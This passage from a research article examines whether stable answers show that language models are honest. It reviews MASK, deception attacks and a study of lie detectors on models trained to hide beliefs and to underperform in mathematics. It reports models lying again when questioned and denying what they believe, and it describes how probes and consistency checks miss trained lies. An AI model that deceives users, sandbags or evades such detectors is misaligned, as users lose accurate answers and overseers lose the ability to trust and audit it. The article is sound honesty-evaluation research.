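If the single run was typical of the ten, then on examples where GPT-4o lied at least once, it lied in an average of 71% of the runs (44.5 divided by 63.0). The same calculation gives 88% for Grok 2, 63% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 37% for Llama 3.2 1B. For the first three models, a user who was lied to and asked again would usually get another lie, and a majority vote would often return a lie too.

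The published figures don't allow the same calculation for honest answers, so they can't show whether lies are less repeatable than honest statements.

### Keeping to a falsehood

In one of MASK's six categories, called "doubling down", the model has already stated a falsehood and the user asks it to confirm the claim. If the model confirms the claim even though its neutral answers contradict it, its answer is both stable and dishonest. These cases make up 11% of the private set.

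Models differ widely in how often they keep deceiving. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) followed up on deceptive answers from models instructed to deceive. OpenAI's o1 deceived again in 91% of these cases, and a Gemini model in 7%. A follow-up question would therefore have exposed most of the Gemini model's lies but few of o1's.

The wording of the follow-up can also matter. After GPT-4o had responded to the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues asked it about its honesty in ways meant to remove the pressure, such as taking it out of its assigned role. Its reports of whether it had lied matched the MASK labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive responses. A model may therefore repeat a lie when questioned within the role but admit it when questioned outside the role.

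A model that withdraws a lie in this way already believed the correct answer, so it hasn't discovered a mistake. Someone who sees only that the answer changed can't tell whether the model confessed to a lie, corrected an honest mistake or gave in to the user.

### When consistent answers are not beliefs

A model can pass MASK's consistency checks without having a belief. If it guesses "yes" or "no" at random, it gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. If it also guesses on the two related questions, it passes the whole test about 6% of the time. A fixed preference for "yes" could raise these rates. If a model passed this way and then gave the opposite answer under pressure, MASK would wrongly count that answer as a lie.

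A model that also misreports its beliefs in response to neutral questions is a more serious problem. Suppose it believes a bridge is unsafe but tells everyone the bridge is safe and answers related questions to match. MASK would record "safe" as its belief. If the model repeated this under pressure, MASK would count it as honest but inaccurate, however many samples were taken.

MASK's assumption is more reasonable for the lies it was built to find, which occur when a prompt gives the model a reason to lie that the neutral questions don't. But the assumption can't support the general conclusion that a model believes whatever it says consistently.

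MASK can also miss lies because it checks only one claim per example. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that models often lie about something else in the same response. When a language model reviewed whole conversations that MASK had labelled honest, it often found lies. The researchers consider this less of a problem for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular response is honest.

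### Lie detectors and verified beliefs

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, looked for evidence of belief beyond consistent answers. In *Did you lie?*, they trained 13 test models to have a hidden belief or behaviour and to deny it when asked. They based all 13 on two closely related 27-billion-parameter Qwen models.

One test model believes that its user is female. When the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. When the user asks directly whether it thinks they are male or female, it says it has no information about their gender. If it gave this reply every time, a test based on direct neutral questions would wrongly count the denial as its belief.

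Cooney and colleagues verified the hidden beliefs by keeping only responses in which the chain of thought clearly showed them. For some of the models, they also wrote new tasks in which the belief was relevant but not mentioned. The models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when based on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. Models trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new mathematics questions.

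These checks matter because a model trained to make a false statement may come to believe it, or may produce it as a reflex without any belief. The researchers reviewed seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. This makes earlier results hard to interpret, since a lie detector hasn't failed if it doesn't flag a false statement that the model believes.

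They then tested four lie detectors:

- **Chain-of-thought judge.** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's reasoning and answer and rates how likely it is that the model lied.
- **Answer probe.** A classifier reads the model's internal activity while it answers.
- **Follow-up probe.** A classifier reads the model's internal activity as it answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it lied in its last message.
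- **Unrelated questions.** A classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions asked after the statement.

The last two resemble stability tests because they add a later step, but they rely on the model's internal activity or probabilities, not on whether it repeats its original answer.

The table shows median results for the three detectors other than the judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest statements cleared, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average. "Prompted lies" are false answers that the original Qwen models gave to trivia questions when prompted to lie.

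| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on the trained models. The answer probe still ranked lies above honest statements fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold for calling something a lie hardly worked. Choosing a better threshold would require verified lies from the same kind of model, which a user would rarely have.

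The chain-of-thought judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This advantage comes partly from the study's design, because the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. Like prefix consistency, the judge needs access to the model's reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't justify high confidence about a model's beliefs, such as being 95% sure that it does not believe it has a particular goal. If half of a model's statements are lies and a detector correctly classifies 65% of both lies and honest statements, a statement it labels honest is honest only 65% of the time, far short of 95%. The researchers think it more plausible that detectors could be useful alongside other methods of auditing a model.

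Even these results may overstate how well the detectors work. Researchers can only test detectors on lies they already have some way to identify, so the tests exclude lies that no current method can reveal. Cooney and colleagues also didn't train any models to evade the detectors.

### Do honest answers come back more often?

If models repeated lies less consistently than sincere statements, agreement could still provide some evidence of honesty. The closest test is in *Think Before You Lie* (2026), by Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind. They gave models dilemmas with an honest option and a deceptive one. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and telling the truth would cost the user a raise.

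For each dilemma, the researchers sampled five chains of reasoning and checked whether the last four led to the same choice as the first. Deceptive choices changed much more often than honest ones in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families. The same was true when the researchers reworded the dilemma or added random noise to the models' internal activity.

As with right and wrong answers, much of this difference could reflect agreement, which the researchers didn't hold constant. Without reasoning first, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. If a model made the honest choice in 80% of fresh samples on every dilemma, resampling would change an honest first choice 20% of the time and a deceptive one 80% of the time.

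Another of their tests is less open to this objection. They stopped chains of reasoning after every sentence and asked the model to choose, using equal numbers of chains that had moved towards honesty and towards deception. In a small Gemma model, honest choices lasted for longer stretches than deceptive ones. This suggests that deception may be less stable for some other reason too, at least in that model.

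Another limitation, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study measured recommendations to deceive rather than what a model would do itself. A model's recommendation to accept undeserved praise may be honest, if it matches the model's judgment of which option is better.

A direct comparison between sincere and insincere statements is still missing. Researchers would need to verify a model's beliefs without relying on repeated answers, then sample both kinds of statement many times and challenge them in the same way. Cooney and colleagues built test models that could provide the verified lies. The models' answers to control questions, about things they have no reason to hide, could provide the sincere statements.
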